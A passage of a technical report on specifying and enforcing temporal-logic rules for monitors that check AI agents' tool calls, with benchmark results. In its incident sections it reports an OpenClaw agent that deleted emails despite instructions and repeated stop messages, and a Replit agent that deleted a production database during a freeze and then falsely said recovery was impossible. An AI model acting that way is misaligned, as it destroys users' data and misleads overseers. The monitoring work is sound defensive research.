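A user may say stop more than once. Bryndin (2010), in *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns*, points out that the catalogue's definitions don't specify whether a scope starts at the first opening event or at each one. The difference matters for existence rules, such as a rule that the agent must send the user a message between every stop and the next resume. The run stop, message, stop, resume satisfies this rule if the scope starts only at the first stop, but it violates the catalogue's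 formula, which starts again at the second stop. For absence rules such as "delete nothing", the two readings agree because the stretch from the first stop contains the stretch from the second.

Cabrera Castillos and colleagues checked the catalogue's formulas by machine. They built one automaton for each pattern and one for each scope, combined them, and compared the results with the formulas. Absence matched in every scope, but several existence and precedence formulas did not, including the "after" version of precedence that failed on the company-card run. The match for absence shows only that the absence and universality formulas define the scopes in the same way, because the researchers derived the scope automata from the catalogue's own universality formulas.

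A single "resume" ends the ban, however many stops came before it. If an administrator has frozen the mailbox and its owner has also said stop, the owner's "go on" would lift both bans. Each person who can say stop therefore needs a separate copy of the rule, and "resume" has to depend on who is speaking. It should also be true only of user messages. Otherwise, an email containing the words "you may continue" could lift the ban when the agent reads it.

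### Deletions at the edge of the scope

The catalogue's scopes include their opening event. This makes no difference as long as a stop is always a separate message. But the program that runs the agent may attach a user's message to the result of the call in progress. If that call was a deletion, a single event is both "delete" and "stop", and all the formulas for "after" and "after-until" are false at that event. The log would then show a violation that neither the agent nor the monitor could have prevented, because the agent made the call before the user spoke and the monitor approved it before there was a stop to see.

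The remedy is the one in the renewal formula for payments, a scope that opens one event later:

```
after:        G(stop → WX G ¬delete)
after-until:  G(stop → WX(¬delete W resume))
```

The notes on Specification Patterns describe the same change for "between", where it means dropping one ¬P. Cabrera Castillos and colleagues mark the change with one bracket, as in "never delete after ] stop unless resume". They wanted to allow such variants without writing a formula for each. The catalogue's method would need 252 formulas to cover 12 patterns and 21 scopes.

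Păun and Chechik had to make the same correction to a robot's rule in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*. After the robot puts an object on a belt, it must not hold another until a sensor at the far end reports. They treat putting down as a change from holding to not holding, and their notation detects a change in the last step before it happens. The robot is still holding the object in that step, so their first formula was false every time the robot put something down. They fixed it by starting the ban in the next step.

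The new after-until formula also drops ¬resume. This condition is redundant in the catalogue's version, because ¬delete W resume is true at once if the event is a resume. With WX, keeping it would do the same harm as the ¬confirm in the renewal formula. For example, a simple test might count the message "stop with the newsletters, but carry on with the spam" as both a stop and a resume. The message would then open no scope, and the agent could go on deleting everything. The catalogue's web pages differ on events that count as both opening and closing a scope. The "between" formula in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* ignores them, while the one in the notes starts a new stretch there if another closing event follows.

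The scope excludes the event that closes it, so a deletion that is also a resume is allowed. This can happen when a tool shows its own dialogue ("Delete 40 messages?") and records the user's click in the result. If the click counts as a resume, one approved deletion lifts the ban on all the others. It is better to define "delete" as a deletion made without asking the user, and to keep "resume" for messages that lift the whole ban.

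Batches are a harder case. Say the agent makes one call to delete 200 messages, and the user writes "stop" while the call is running. The call is one event, and its place in the trace depends on the logging:

- If the log places a call where it starts, the trace is delete, stop. All three formulas are true, although most of the mail may have disappeared after the stop.
- If the log places a call where it finishes, the trace is stop, delete. "After" and after-until are false, although the agent obeyed every instruction it had when it made the call.

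No choice of scope can stop a deletion call that is already running when the user says stop, because a monitor that checks calls can't act inside one. The monitor can treat the start and finish of a call as separate events and forbid only starts after a stop, so that the agent is at fault only for calls it starts after the stop. To limit the damage, the owner needs a second rule on the size of each call, such as G ¬delete_over_10, where delete_over_10 is true of any call that deletes more than ten messages. With both rules, if the agent makes one call at a time, at most ten messages can be deleted after the user says stop.

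### Read-only mode

"Stay in read-only mode until I release you" is the same kind of rule turned round. Instead of forbidding a bad event, it requires every event to be harmless, which is universality in the after-until scope:

```
G((lock ∧ ¬release) → (readonly W release))
```

The Specification Patterns' *Universality Property Pattern* page describes universality as absence of the negation. If "write" is true for exactly the events where "readonly" is false, then readonly W release and ¬write W release are equivalent.

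In practice people write the two propositions as lists of tools, and the lists are rarely exact opposites. An absence rule for the mailbox might list "delete" and "move to trash", but an agent could still create a filter that deletes all new mail from a sender, because nobody listed that tool. A universality rule lists what the agent may do, such as search, read and send messages to the user, so it blocks the filter and any tool added later. It also blocks harmless tools that nobody listed, such as a calendar lookup, but for a freeze that is normally better than allowing a deletion.

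The list must also cover user messages. If "readonly" is false of them, the user breaks the rule by asking how things are going.

"Mode" can also mean a setting that is switched on and off. Dwyer and colleagues explain that when a formalism records only events, a condition that holds throughout an interval becomes two requirements, that an event turns it on and that no event turns it off during the interval. If the agent has a tool for changing its own permissions, the rule would be that it doesn't switch back to write access before the release. This rule is short and requires monitoring only one tool, but it protects the mailbox only if read-only mode blocks every write.

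### The OpenClaw agent and the inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, adds that Yue repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, without effect. She had to run to the Mac mini to stop it. The story comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and TechCrunch could not independently verify the details, according to AIChief.

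Two rules apply to this run. Yue's original instruction is the third row of the table with archiving added: ¬(delete ∨ archive) W approve. A monitor enforcing it would have needed access to the agent's calls to the mail service and any message from Yue that gave permission. It would have blocked the first deletion, so no one would have had to say stop.

The messages from the phone fall under the after-until rule. A monitor enforcing only that rule would have allowed every deletion before the first "stop" and blocked the later ones, apart from any call already running. It would have needed to receive Yue's messages when they arrived. If OpenClaw had held them back until the model finished its current work, the trace would have listed the deletions before the stop, and every formula would have been true. Even with perfect logging, the "between" formula would have been true despite the deletions,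 because Yue ended the run at the computer instead of telling the agent to go on, so the trace has the form stop, delete, end.

Yue suspects that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, in which the agent's program shortens a long conversation to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. A monitor outside the model avoids this particular failure because it keeps its record of the ban outside the conversation.

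### The Replit agent and the database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

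A freeze is an after-until rule. It starts when someone declares it and lasts until someone lifts it, with no deadline for doing so. The formula would have blocked the deletion if two conditions were met.

The first condition concerns the forbidden proposition. If it covers only edits to code files, as "code freeze" suggests, a command sent to the database doesn't violate the rule, even if it deletes data. The monitor would have needed to see database commands and know which database they went to. This is difficult if the agent runs them through a general command-line tool, because the tool's name is the same for a harmless query and a deletion. A command that adapts a database to a new layout can also drop tables without containing the word "delete". A universality rule avoids having to guess which commands delete data by allowing only a short list of read commands during the freeze. Refusing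 writes at the database is safer still, because it also blocks writes by scripts that the monitor doesn't observe.

The freeze must also be an event in the trace, which could be a problem in a long project. Lemkin found the deletion on day 9 of his experiment, according to Tom's Hardware. If a user declares a freeze in one session and the agent starts a new run the next morning, the new trace contains no freeze event, so the after-until formula never applies and the agent can delete the database without violating it. To carry the freeze over, the monitor has to start the new run with the ban already in force, which again gives a precedence rule, ¬change W lift.

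"Lift" has to come from Lemkin, not from the agent's description of the situation. After the deletion, the agent claimed that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025), but The Stack quotes Replit's documentation on a rollback feature that also undoes database changes. There would have been little reason to base a monitor on this agent's word about whether the freeze was still on.

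## How is a limit on repeated actions written?

Absence allows an action zero times. "Modify an order at most once" allows it one time, and its formula is an absence rule that starts just after the first modification:

```
G(modify → WX G ¬modify)
```

As in the renewal formula for payments, the weak next keeps a modification from breaking its own ban.

The formula covers a single order. If the agent handles two orders in one run, the monitor needs a separate copy of the formula for each, like the travel agent's copy for each route. Otherwise a change to one order uses up the allowance for the other.

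For a higher limit, the formula goes inside itself, with one more layer for each extra occurrence.

| Limit on P | Formula | States of the automaton |
|--|--|--|
| At most once | G(P → WX G ¬P) | 3 |
| At most twice | G(P → WX G(P → WX G ¬P)) | 4 |
| At most three times | G(P → WX G(P → WX G(P → WX G ¬P))) | 5 |

The automaton has one state for each count from zero up to the limit and one for "violated", so a limit of k needs k + 2 states. A computer can easily handle the 102 states needed for a limit of 100, but a person would struggle to proofread a formula with 100 layers.

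The rule "Retry a failed job at most three times" needs four layers if P is "submit", because the original submission uses one layer but is not a retry. Three layers would allow only two retries.

### The catalogue's formula counts blocks

The catalogue's entry for such limits is bounded existence, whose global formula for "at most two" is ¬P W (P W (¬P W (P W G ¬P))). *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* lists it under the heading "transitions to P-states occur at most 2 times", because it counts the times P becomes true and ignores how long P then lasts. Suppose a shop allows at most two refunds:

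```
in a row         refund  refund  refund
with messages    refund  message  refund  message  refund
two blocks       refund  refund  message  refund  refund
```

| Run | Refunds | Catalogue's formula | Nested formula |
|--|--|--|--|
| in a row | 3 | true | false |
| with messages | 3 | false | false |
| two blocks | 4 | true | false |

In the first run, event 1 is a refund, so the part of the formula after the first W must be true there. That part begins with P W, which is satisfied if P stays true to the end of the run, as it does here. The formula would therefore also be true of a run consisting only of a thousand refunds.

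The catalogue's formula therefore detects excess refunds when the agent reports to the user after each one, but not when it issues them without pausing, as often happens in a runaway loop.

The formula is correct for the lasting conditions it was designed for, such as an elevator's stay at a floor. Specification Patterns gives another example, in which one process may enter its critical region (code that only one process may run at a time) at most twice while another process waits. Each visit counts as one entry, however many steps the process spends inside. In this *state-based* reading, P describes how things are at a given moment, and the number of steps it lasts depends on how detailed the model of the system is. In an *event-based* reading, P is something that happens, so three occurrences in a row count as three.

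The event-based limit needs its WX, because no combination of G, F, U and W can replace it. Chechik and Păun explain that a formula is closed under stuttering if repeating a state never changes whether the formula is true, and that every formula without a "next" operator has this property. Engineers want this property because fast model-checking methods depend on it. But a run with one refund and a run with three in a row differ only by repetition, so no formula without "next" can tell them apart unless it uses a proposition that distinguishes the refunds from each other.

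The catalogue does contain an event-based version, among its regular expressions. Specification Patterns gives this expression for "event P occurs at most k times":

```
(([- P]*; P)?)^k; [- P]*
```

Each of the k optional groups matches exactly one P and any other events before it. If k is 2, no group is left to match a third refund, whatever comes between the refunds. The expression works for any k, whereas the page with the LTL formulas covers only k = 2.

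Only one of the 555 specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected was a bounded-existence requirement, so the difference between the two versions was unlikely to cause problems in their survey. For agents, the event-based version should be the default because a tool call is an event. The state-based version suits limits on conditions that last, such as "the agent may leave read-only mode at most twice". It works there only if the proposition is true of every event that happens while the mailbox is writable.

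### Which calls count

"Modify at most once" leaves open whether a failed call counts toward the limit, and there are three reasonable answers. In the formulas below, "failed" is true of a call whose result shows that nothing changed, and "modify_ok" is true of a modification whose result confirms success. Both are false for a call that times out.

| What counts | Formula | Retry after a failure | Retry after a timeout |
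|--|--|--|--|
| Every attempt | G(modify → WX G ¬modify) | blocked | blocked |
| Every possible success | G((modify ∧ ¬failed) → WX G ¬modify) | allowed | blocked |
| Every confirmed success | G(modify_ok → WX G ¬modify) | allowed | allowed |

All three formulas forbid a further *attempt*. "At most one success" would more literally be G(modify_ok → WX G ¬modify_ok), but a monitor can't enforce that because it has to decide before the call runs. The monitor learns whether the call succeeded only afterwards, when the second change has already happened.

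Counting possible successes is usually the best choice for changes that must not happen twice, for the same reason as with the declined card.

A limit on attempts is simpler but can be stricter than the owner intended. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. They tested it on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. One of their rules for the benchmark's online shop, retail.modify_once, allows one modification per order, which they say is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. This rule applied to 158 of the calls that the monitor stopped, about twice as many as any other rule on the order of events. The matching rule for exchanges applied to 7.

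Many of those 158 calls may therefore have been acceptable under the shop's policy, so Sankar and colleagues leave their stricter rules out when they count violations by agents that ran without the monitor. Success on the shop tasks fell from 73.9% without the monitor to 66.0% with it, even when the monitor explained its refusals, whereas success on the airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. The limit on modifications may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the shop's confirmation rule stopped almost as many calls (143).

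A limit can become too strict if it counts failed attempts, or if it counts different kinds of change together, so that correcting the delivery address uses up the customer's chance to swap an item.

An agent may also send two calls at once. When the monitor checks the second call, the first has no result yet, so a rule that counts results does not count the first. *LeanGuard* therefore records a reservation before an approved call runs. The reservation makes a single-use operation unavailable immediately, and it remains if the outcome stays unknown. In this report's terms, the monitor logs the start of each call as a separate event and counts these starts. It may stop counting a call once a result shows that the call failed.

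Calls that the monitor refused should not count toward the limit. Suppose an agent may modify an order only once, and the confirmation rule blocks its first try because it didn't ask the customer. If the log records the refused call as a modification, the agent has used up its only attempt and can't make the change even after the customer says yes.

### The Slurm resubmissions

If failures don't count toward the limit, the agent may repeat a failing call forever, and for some actions the failures account for most of the cost. Li and colleagues found such a case in NVIDIA's skills for Slurm, a program that queues jobs on a computing cluster. The skills set no limit on retries, and the agent kept submitting GPU jobs after evaluations had failed. NVIDIA acknowledged this as a real cost concern. The test itself used no GPU time because, as in the Databricks run, stand-ins that only log calls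 replaced the external programs.

The limit here should count attempts, because a job uses GPU time whether or not it succeeds. A limit on successes would never have taken effect. With a limit of four submissions, a monitor would have blocked the fifth.

*VIGIL* lists the cause of the gap as a missing retry bound in its table of findings, but calls it a missing liveness specification in the text. These are different kinds of rule. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, and any run so far can be continued in a way that satisfies it. If the retry limit is four, no continuation can undo a fifth submission, so a retry limit is a safety property, like the limit on quotes. Dwyer and colleagues likewise compare bounded existence to bounded overtaking, a known safety property that limits how often one process can go ahead of another that is waiting.

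The liveness rule closest to a retry limit is "the agent eventually stops resubmitting", or F G ¬submit. On an endless run, it permits any finite number of submissions. On a run that ends, it only requires that the last event not be a submission, so an agent that submits 10,000 jobs and then sends the user a message satisfies it.

Another liveness rule would require every failure to lead eventually to a success or a hand-off to a person. The retry limit doesn't include this sensible requirement, since an agent that gives up without telling anyone stays within the limit. The requirement doesn't replace the limit either, because the agent can submit any number of jobs before it hands off.

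None of *VIGIL*'s six named forms counts occurrences, but its language also allows free combinations of "not", "and" and "at some earlier point", which are enough to express a limit. "At most two submissions" becomes a ban on any submission preceded by a submission that was itself preceded by one. As with the nested formula, raising the limit by one adds a layer.

### A limit between a failure and a hand-off

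A limit for the whole run is often too broad. An operator might prefer the agent to make at most three more attempts after a failure and then wait for a person. The phrase "three attempts between failure and hand-off" suggests the "between" scope, but as in the stop rule, that scope imposes no limit if the hand-off never happens. The rule needs the after-until scope, which applies even then.

The formula is easier to read when built in steps. L0 below means "no submission until a hand-off", L1 means "at most one", and so on:

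```
L0 = ¬submit W handoff
L1 = ¬submit W (handoff ∨ (submit ∧ WX L0))
L2 = ¬submit W (handoff ∨ (submit ∧ WX L1))
L3 = ¬submit W (handoff ∨ (submit ∧ WX L2))

rule:  G(fail → WX L3)
```

L0 is the absence rule from the mailbox. Each later line allows one submission and then applies the line above it from the next event. Two short runs show the effect:

```
too many     fail  submit  fail  submit  fail  submit  fail  submit
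handed off   fail  submit  fail  submit  fail  submit  fail  handoff  submit
```

The first run violates the rule because its last event is the fourth submission since the first failure. Each new failure starts its own count, but the count from the first failure continues, so later failures don't loosen the rule. In the second run, the hand-off ends all the counts, so the last submission is allowed.

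The WX after "fail" matters when one event is both "submit" and "fail", as when a submission reports its own failure. Without it, the original submission would count as one of the three attempts. The catalogue's after-until formula for bounded existence counts blocks, as the global one does, so it would allow any number of submissions in a row.

"Handoff", like "resume", needs a careful definition. It should be true only when a person replies to the agent's request for help. If it were true when the agent sent the request, the agent could end the count by itself. It could write to an operator who is asleep, resubmit, fail, and get three more attempts. A successful job should probably end the count as well. Otherwise, a failure in the morning would still limit an unrelated job in the afternoon. In that case, "handoff ∨ success" replaces "handoff" throughout.

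### Counters

A monitor can also keep the number outside the formula. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a system that turns LTLf rules into automata, and one of its propositions compares the number of calls to a tool with a fixed bound. The limit of four submissions then becomes:

```
G(Cnt(submit) ≤ 4)
```

The monitor updates the counter and checks the comparison at each event, so the automaton receives only a yes or a no. The automaton needs two states, "fine so far" and "violated", whatever the limit, so raising the limit from 4 to 100 means changing one number.

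The advantage of counters grows when several limits apply together. A single automaton that enforces a limit of 100 on each of five tools would need more than ten billion states, one for each combination of counts. Using a separate automaton for each limit avoids this problem, as does using counters.

Counters can also hold sums, which matter more than counts when the limit is on money. If an agent may spend 100 euros and has spent 60, the monitor should allow a payment of 40 and block one of 70. A formula without counters would need a proposition for each possible amount and a layer or state for each possible total. A counter that tracks confirmations minus payments could also enforce the rule that payments never outnumber confirmations, which no LTLf formula can express.

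The nested formulas handle scopes better than the counter does. Xiao and colleagues count the tool's calls over the whole session, which fits a global limit but not "three attempts after a failure until a hand-off". For that, the monitor would have to start the counter only after a failure and reset it at each hand-off. Whoever writes that code has to settle the same questions as the author of the formula, such as whether the opening event counts, but without an exact formula to check the answer against.

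A counter can also be off by one. The comparison "≤ 4" allows four submissions if the counter includes the call under review, but five if it includes only earlier calls, because the count is still 4 when the agent proposes the fifth. Testing the monitor with one submission more than the limit shows whether the counter includes the call under review.

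## How can a duty to do something later be checked in a run that ends?

Stop rules and limits forbid calls, so a monitor can enforce them by refusing a call. Other rules require the agent to act. Suppose a travel agent has to send the customer a receipt after every booking and has to log a summary at some point in the run. In the catalogue, the first rule is response and the second is existence:

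```
response:   G(book → F send_receipt)
existence:  F log_summary
```

Sending a receipt and logging a summary are both obligations that the agent can still meet at any point before the run ends, so no call makes a violation certain. A monitor that blocks only calls that make a violation certain therefore lets the agent book a flight, make a hundred other calls and finish without sending a receipt.

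Xiao and colleagues prove a related result for ContrAgent, which uses the same rules to block calls during a run and to grade the finished log. The two uses agree on every safety property if the rule's assumptions about the agent's environment hold. They can disagree on a response rule, because the monitor lets every call through and the finished log then fails the rule.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

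"Not violated yet" covers a run in which the customer is waiting for a receipt and a run in which nobody is waiting for anything. A monitor that can only answer "true", "false" or "unknown" gives the answer "unknown" in both cases. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, split "unknown" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". They had runs in mind that never end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define the same four verdicts for runs that do end:

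- Permanently satisfied: the rule is true of the run so far and stays true however the run continues.
- Currently satisfied: the rule is true of the run so far, but some continuation makes it false.
- Currently violated: the rule is false of the run so far, but some continuation makes it true.
- Permanently violated: the rule is false of the run so far and stays false however the run continues.

The table follows one run under the two duties and a limit of one booking, G(book → WX G ¬book).

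| Event | Receipt after every booking | Summary logged | At most one booking |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 search | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 2 book | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 3 send_receipt | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 4 book | currently violated | currently violated | permanently violated |
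| 5 log_summary | currently violated | permanently satisfied | permanently violated |
| 6 send_receipt | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | permanently violated |

When the run ends, the current verdict becomes final. The agent would break the receipt rule if this run stopped after event 5, but would keep it if the run stopped after event 6.

A monitor can determine the verdicts from the rule's automaton. The rule is true of the run so far if the automaton is in an accepting state, and the verdict is permanent if every state the automaton can still reach gives the same verdict. The automaton for the receipt rule has two states, "no receipt owed" and "receipt owed". The run can always move from one to the other, so the rule's verdict is never permanent. Earlier tools coloured automaton states by verdict in this way, and De Giacomo and colleagues were the first to prove the method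 correct.

A verdict of "currently violated" doesn't justify blocking a call. The booking at event 2 puts the receipt rule in that state, so a monitor that blocked such calls would forbid all bookings. ContrAgent therefore blocks only on permanent violations. The verdict is still useful as a reminder. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an agent may install software on certain machines only if it accepts a duty to notify the company's chief information security officer. The program between the agent and its tools allows the installation and adds the duty to the tool's result, where the agent will read it but can ignore it.

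### Making "done" wait for the duty

The duties become enforceable if the agent has to call a tool named "done" to finish:

```
response:   G(book → (¬done W send_receipt))
existence:  ¬done W log_summary
```

Both formulas are safety properties. The first is absence in the after-until scope, the same form as the cancellation formula for payments. The second is precedence, with "done" as the action that needs a precondition. Calling "done" while the agent owes a receipt would be a violation regardless of what followed, so the monitor refuses the call and the run continues.

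Three runs show how the new receipt rule differs from the old one:

```
receipt sent   book  send_receipt  done
forgotten      book  done
cut off        book
```

| Run | G(book → F send_receipt) | G(book → (¬done W send_receipt)) |
|--|--|--|
| receipt sent | true | true |
| forgotten | false | false, and certain at "done" |
| cut off | false | true |

The two rules differ only on runs that stop without "done". If ¬done W send_receipt holds from the booking onwards and "done" comes later, the receipt must have come first. So the original duty combines a ban on declaring "done" before sending the receipt with a requirement that the run reach "done", and the monitor can enforce only the ban.

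The monitor must also be able to refuse "done". Many agents finish by writing a final message without calling a tool, so the program that runs the agent has to treat that message as the "done" call and return control to the model if a duty is still open.

Some duties need no condition on "done" because the agent can plan them together with the call that triggers them. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a checker for an in-car assistant that examines a draft of the assistant's actions before any run. In one example, a drafted action triggers a rule about windows open beyond position 20. The driver's window is at 25 and the passenger's at 100, and neither the draft nor the earlier calls close them. The checker works out the two missing calls, one to close each window, and returns them to the assistant.

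### When the agent cannot meet the duty

A run can stop without "done" because it crashes, the user closes the program, or it reaches a time limit. The monitor then has nothing to refuse, so the owner should also check the finished log against the original response formula, which is false if the duty is still open. If the agent resumes the work in a new run, the monitor has to start that run with the duty already open, just as it has to carry over a code freeze. If the agent doesn't resume the work, an ordinary program can go through the logs and send the missing receipts.

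Receipts can also fail to send. As with the Databricks version check, the formula should test the result, using "receipt_ok", which is true only if the result confirms that the mail went out. Likewise, "book" should be true only of bookings that succeeded, or the formula would require a receipt for a flight the customer doesn't have.

But if the mail server is down all day, "receipt_ok" never comes true and the agent can never finish. It will probably keep trying. If another rule limits it to three attempts, it can then neither send the receipt nor call "done", although each rule is sensible by itself. The rule needs a second way out:

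```
G(book → (¬done W (receipt_ok ∨ reported)))
```

Here "reported" is true of a message to the support staff that comes after a failed attempt to send the receipt. Without that condition, the agent could meet the requirement by writing to support every time and never sending a receipt.

A duty can also lapse. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's pending duties as the actions that the user's latest decision authorises, minus those already completed, so the duties change when the user changes the decision. The agent must complete an action within a fixed horizon only if the approval still stands and the action is still feasible. In the travel example, cancelling the booking would end the duty to send a receipt, so "cancel" would also go on the right-hand side of W.

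When a duty can be closed in several ways, the log should show which one applied. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a ledger kept during the run, in which each duty is pending, active, verified or waived. An owner who sees many waived receipts can look for a broken mail server, a problem that would be hidden if the log recorded only "rule satisfied".

### Deadlines, and nothing in between

A response rule can set a deadline. Li and colleagues include a bounded form in VIGIL that requires the response within a fixed number of events. For two events, it amounts to:

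```
G(book → X(send_receipt ∨ X send_receipt))
```

In the run "book, search, search", the violation is certain at event 3, so the monitor has to refuse the second search and every other call except the receipt. A user message at event 3 would also break the rule, but the monitor can't refuse a message from the user. The deadline should therefore count only the agent's own actions, as the traces in VIGIL and ContrAgent do.

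A formula with a deadline still needs the condition on "done". If the run stops right after the booking, the formula is false, but no violation was certain while the agent could still act. Replacing both X's with WX makes the formula a safety property, but it is then true of a run that stops early without a receipt.

A monitor that only records violations can attach a further duty to a missed deadline. De Giacomo and colleagues call this a compensation constraint, a rule that takes effect when another rule becomes permanently violated. For example, an agent that misses the deadline for sending a receipt might have to telephone the customer. This works for a bounded response because the run continues after the deadline. A plain response rule has no deadline, so a violation is certain only once the run is over, and someone other than the agent has to compensate for it.

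Constrained response, the form that the stop rule took when U replaced W, also suits receipts. If the agent must send the receipt before it makes another booking, the formula is:

```
G(book → X(¬book U send_receipt))
```

The strong until combines a weak until, ¬book W send_receipt, with the demand that the receipt eventually come. The monitor can enforce the first part at once by refusing a second booking while a receipt is outstanding. The second part again needs the condition on "done". One formula covers both:

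```
G(book → WX((¬book ∧ ¬done) W send_receipt))
```

Unlike plain response, this rule also gives every booking its own receipt.

### Only the last version counts

Some duties concern the final state of the work. An agent may save a spreadsheet several times, and the owner only cares that the last saved version has no formula errors. Let "save" be true of every save, and let "clean" be true of a save whose result shows no errors. An absence rule against saves with errors is too strict, because an agent that corrects its own mistake would still break it. VIGIL's plain response form is also too strict, because it would require a clean save strictly after every save. No save follows the last one, so every run with a save would fail.

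VIGIL has a "resolved" form for such cases. In LTLf it is:

```
G(save → (clean ∨ X F(clean ∨ save)))
```

The rule requires each save to be clean or followed by another save, so only the last save in a run has to be clean. A run with a faulty save and then a clean one satisfies the rule, but a run with a clean save and then a faulty one violates it.

The catalogue's response formula, G(save → F clean), is equivalent to the previous formula. Its F includes the present event, so a clean save satisfies the duty it creates, and a clean save at the end also satisfies the duties created by all earlier saves. As with orders and routes, each file needs its own copy of the rule.

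VIGIL judges open duties when the run ends, so it reports a faulty last version but does not prevent it. With G(save → (¬done W clean)), the monitor would block "done" until the agent had saved a clean version, and a later save with errors would block it again.

### How MENTOR handles open duties

Duties can conflict. Suppose a receipt and a log entry are both due at the next event after a booking. The agent makes one call at a time, so once it has booked, it will miss one of the deadlines. To prevent this, the monitor must look ahead and refuse the booking.

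MENTOR, the monitor that Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, does this by turning the rules into a game. A language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments, first translates a manual into LTLf formulas and constraints on call arguments. A second model generates test runs and labels them as allowed or forbidden. An ordinary program then compares the formulas' verdicts with the labels, and a third model settles disagreements. Anand and colleagues stress that agreement on the test runs does not prove the formulas correct.

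A program then compiles the formulas into a graph of a game between the agent and its environment, in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the result. Each position represents the requirements that the rest of the run must meet. The program marks a call as unsafe if it violates a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps to fulfil an open duty.

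In their travel example, a user wants to go from Toronto to Chicago. The distance rule and the duty to complete a booking apply, and the manual forbids flights under 500 km. At the start, both booking calls and "done" are unsafe, and the distance check is progressing. After the check returns 700 km, booking a flight is progressing, but "done" remains unsafe because the agent has not yet completed a booking. Once a booking succeeds, "done" is progressing. If every booking failed, the duty would remain unmet.

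The monitor handles arguments separately. The user asked for business class, which the manual allows only when the reason is urgent and no economy seat is free. The monitor blocks the business-class call, and a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, finds that "economy" is allowed.

The monitor gives the agent advice along with its verdict. If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, the reply quotes the rule and gives the exact call to make first. The agent may make any safe call, but if the call doesn't advance its duties, the result comes with a list of the open duties and a suggested next call. If the agent's owner has access to the model's probabilities for each next token, MENTOR can also act while the model writes a call. It prevents the model from writing the names of unsafe tools and makes the names of tools that advance the agent's duties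 more likely. This increase grows with every step in which the agent fails to make a call that advances its duties.

On MANTRA, a set of tasks with written manuals, an agent may make 40 calls, and MENTOR stops refusing "done" after 25 even if duties are still open. This lets an agent end the run when it can't meet a duty, but it also means that an accepted "done" doesn't guarantee that the agent met every duty.

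### What the experiments found

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks passed in the four MANTRA domains for two commercial models, with the advice delivered as text. Standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
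|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Operations | 47 | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 43 | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 57 | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 44 | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

On a second benchmark, AgentOrca, the gains were much larger for small models. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, passed none of the 51 banking tasks without MENTOR and 76% with it. Qwen3.6, a stronger model with 27 billion parameters, went from 82% to 90%.

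MENTOR mainly made the commercial models more consistent. The share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs fell for Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of the four MANTRA domains, and fell from 95% to 86% for GPT-5.4 mini in Sneaky Sasquatch.

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of advice and open duties compares MENTOR with AgentSpec, a rule language whose monitor blocks calls but doesn't suggest alternatives. Anand and colleagues used their own translation process to write rules for both systems. On 43 Operations tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed 28% alone, 19% with AgentSpec and 58% with MENTOR. On the retail tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR (33% against 31%). The systems differ in other respects too, and no experiment removed only the advice or only the block on "done", so how much each contributed to the gain is unknown.

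The case for advice is clearer in the individual runs. In the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, and 5 runs ended without any flight because the agent didn't find the permitted alternative. In another task, the agent archived a scan report, as it had to before finishing, but DynaGuard, which relies on a language model's judgement, kept blocking "done" because it wrongly judged the report to be still missing. A formula over recorded events can't make that mistake if its propositions are right.

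An agent may ignore advice about what to do next. Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium and tried to hand over milk without checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call, and its message gave the inventory check as the next step, but the agent kept repeating the blocked call and the run ended with the patient untreated. When MENTOR adjusted the model's probabilities instead, the agent checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

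MENTOR also depends on a language model to turn the task and free-text results into propositions. With GPT-4.1 in this role, the Qwen3 agent passed 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in all three runs. With Gemma 4, it passed only 7%, which is worse than the 33% it passed without a monitor on the stricter five-run measure.

The unmonitored Qwen3 agent passed 45% of the 47 Operations tasks in one table of the paper and 28% in another, so smaller gains for a single model and domain may be noise. Anand and colleagues also say that MENTOR does not suit tasks in which the agent has to talk with people, because it only checks tool calls. MENTOR would therefore be unable to check a receipt that the agent writes into the chat.

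### Rules that hold because nothing happened

An agent that never books satisfies G(book → F send_receipt) vacuously, meaning that the rule holds only because its trigger never occurred. This verdict is correct when the customer only wanted to know a price, but the owner can't learn from it whether the agent sends receipts.

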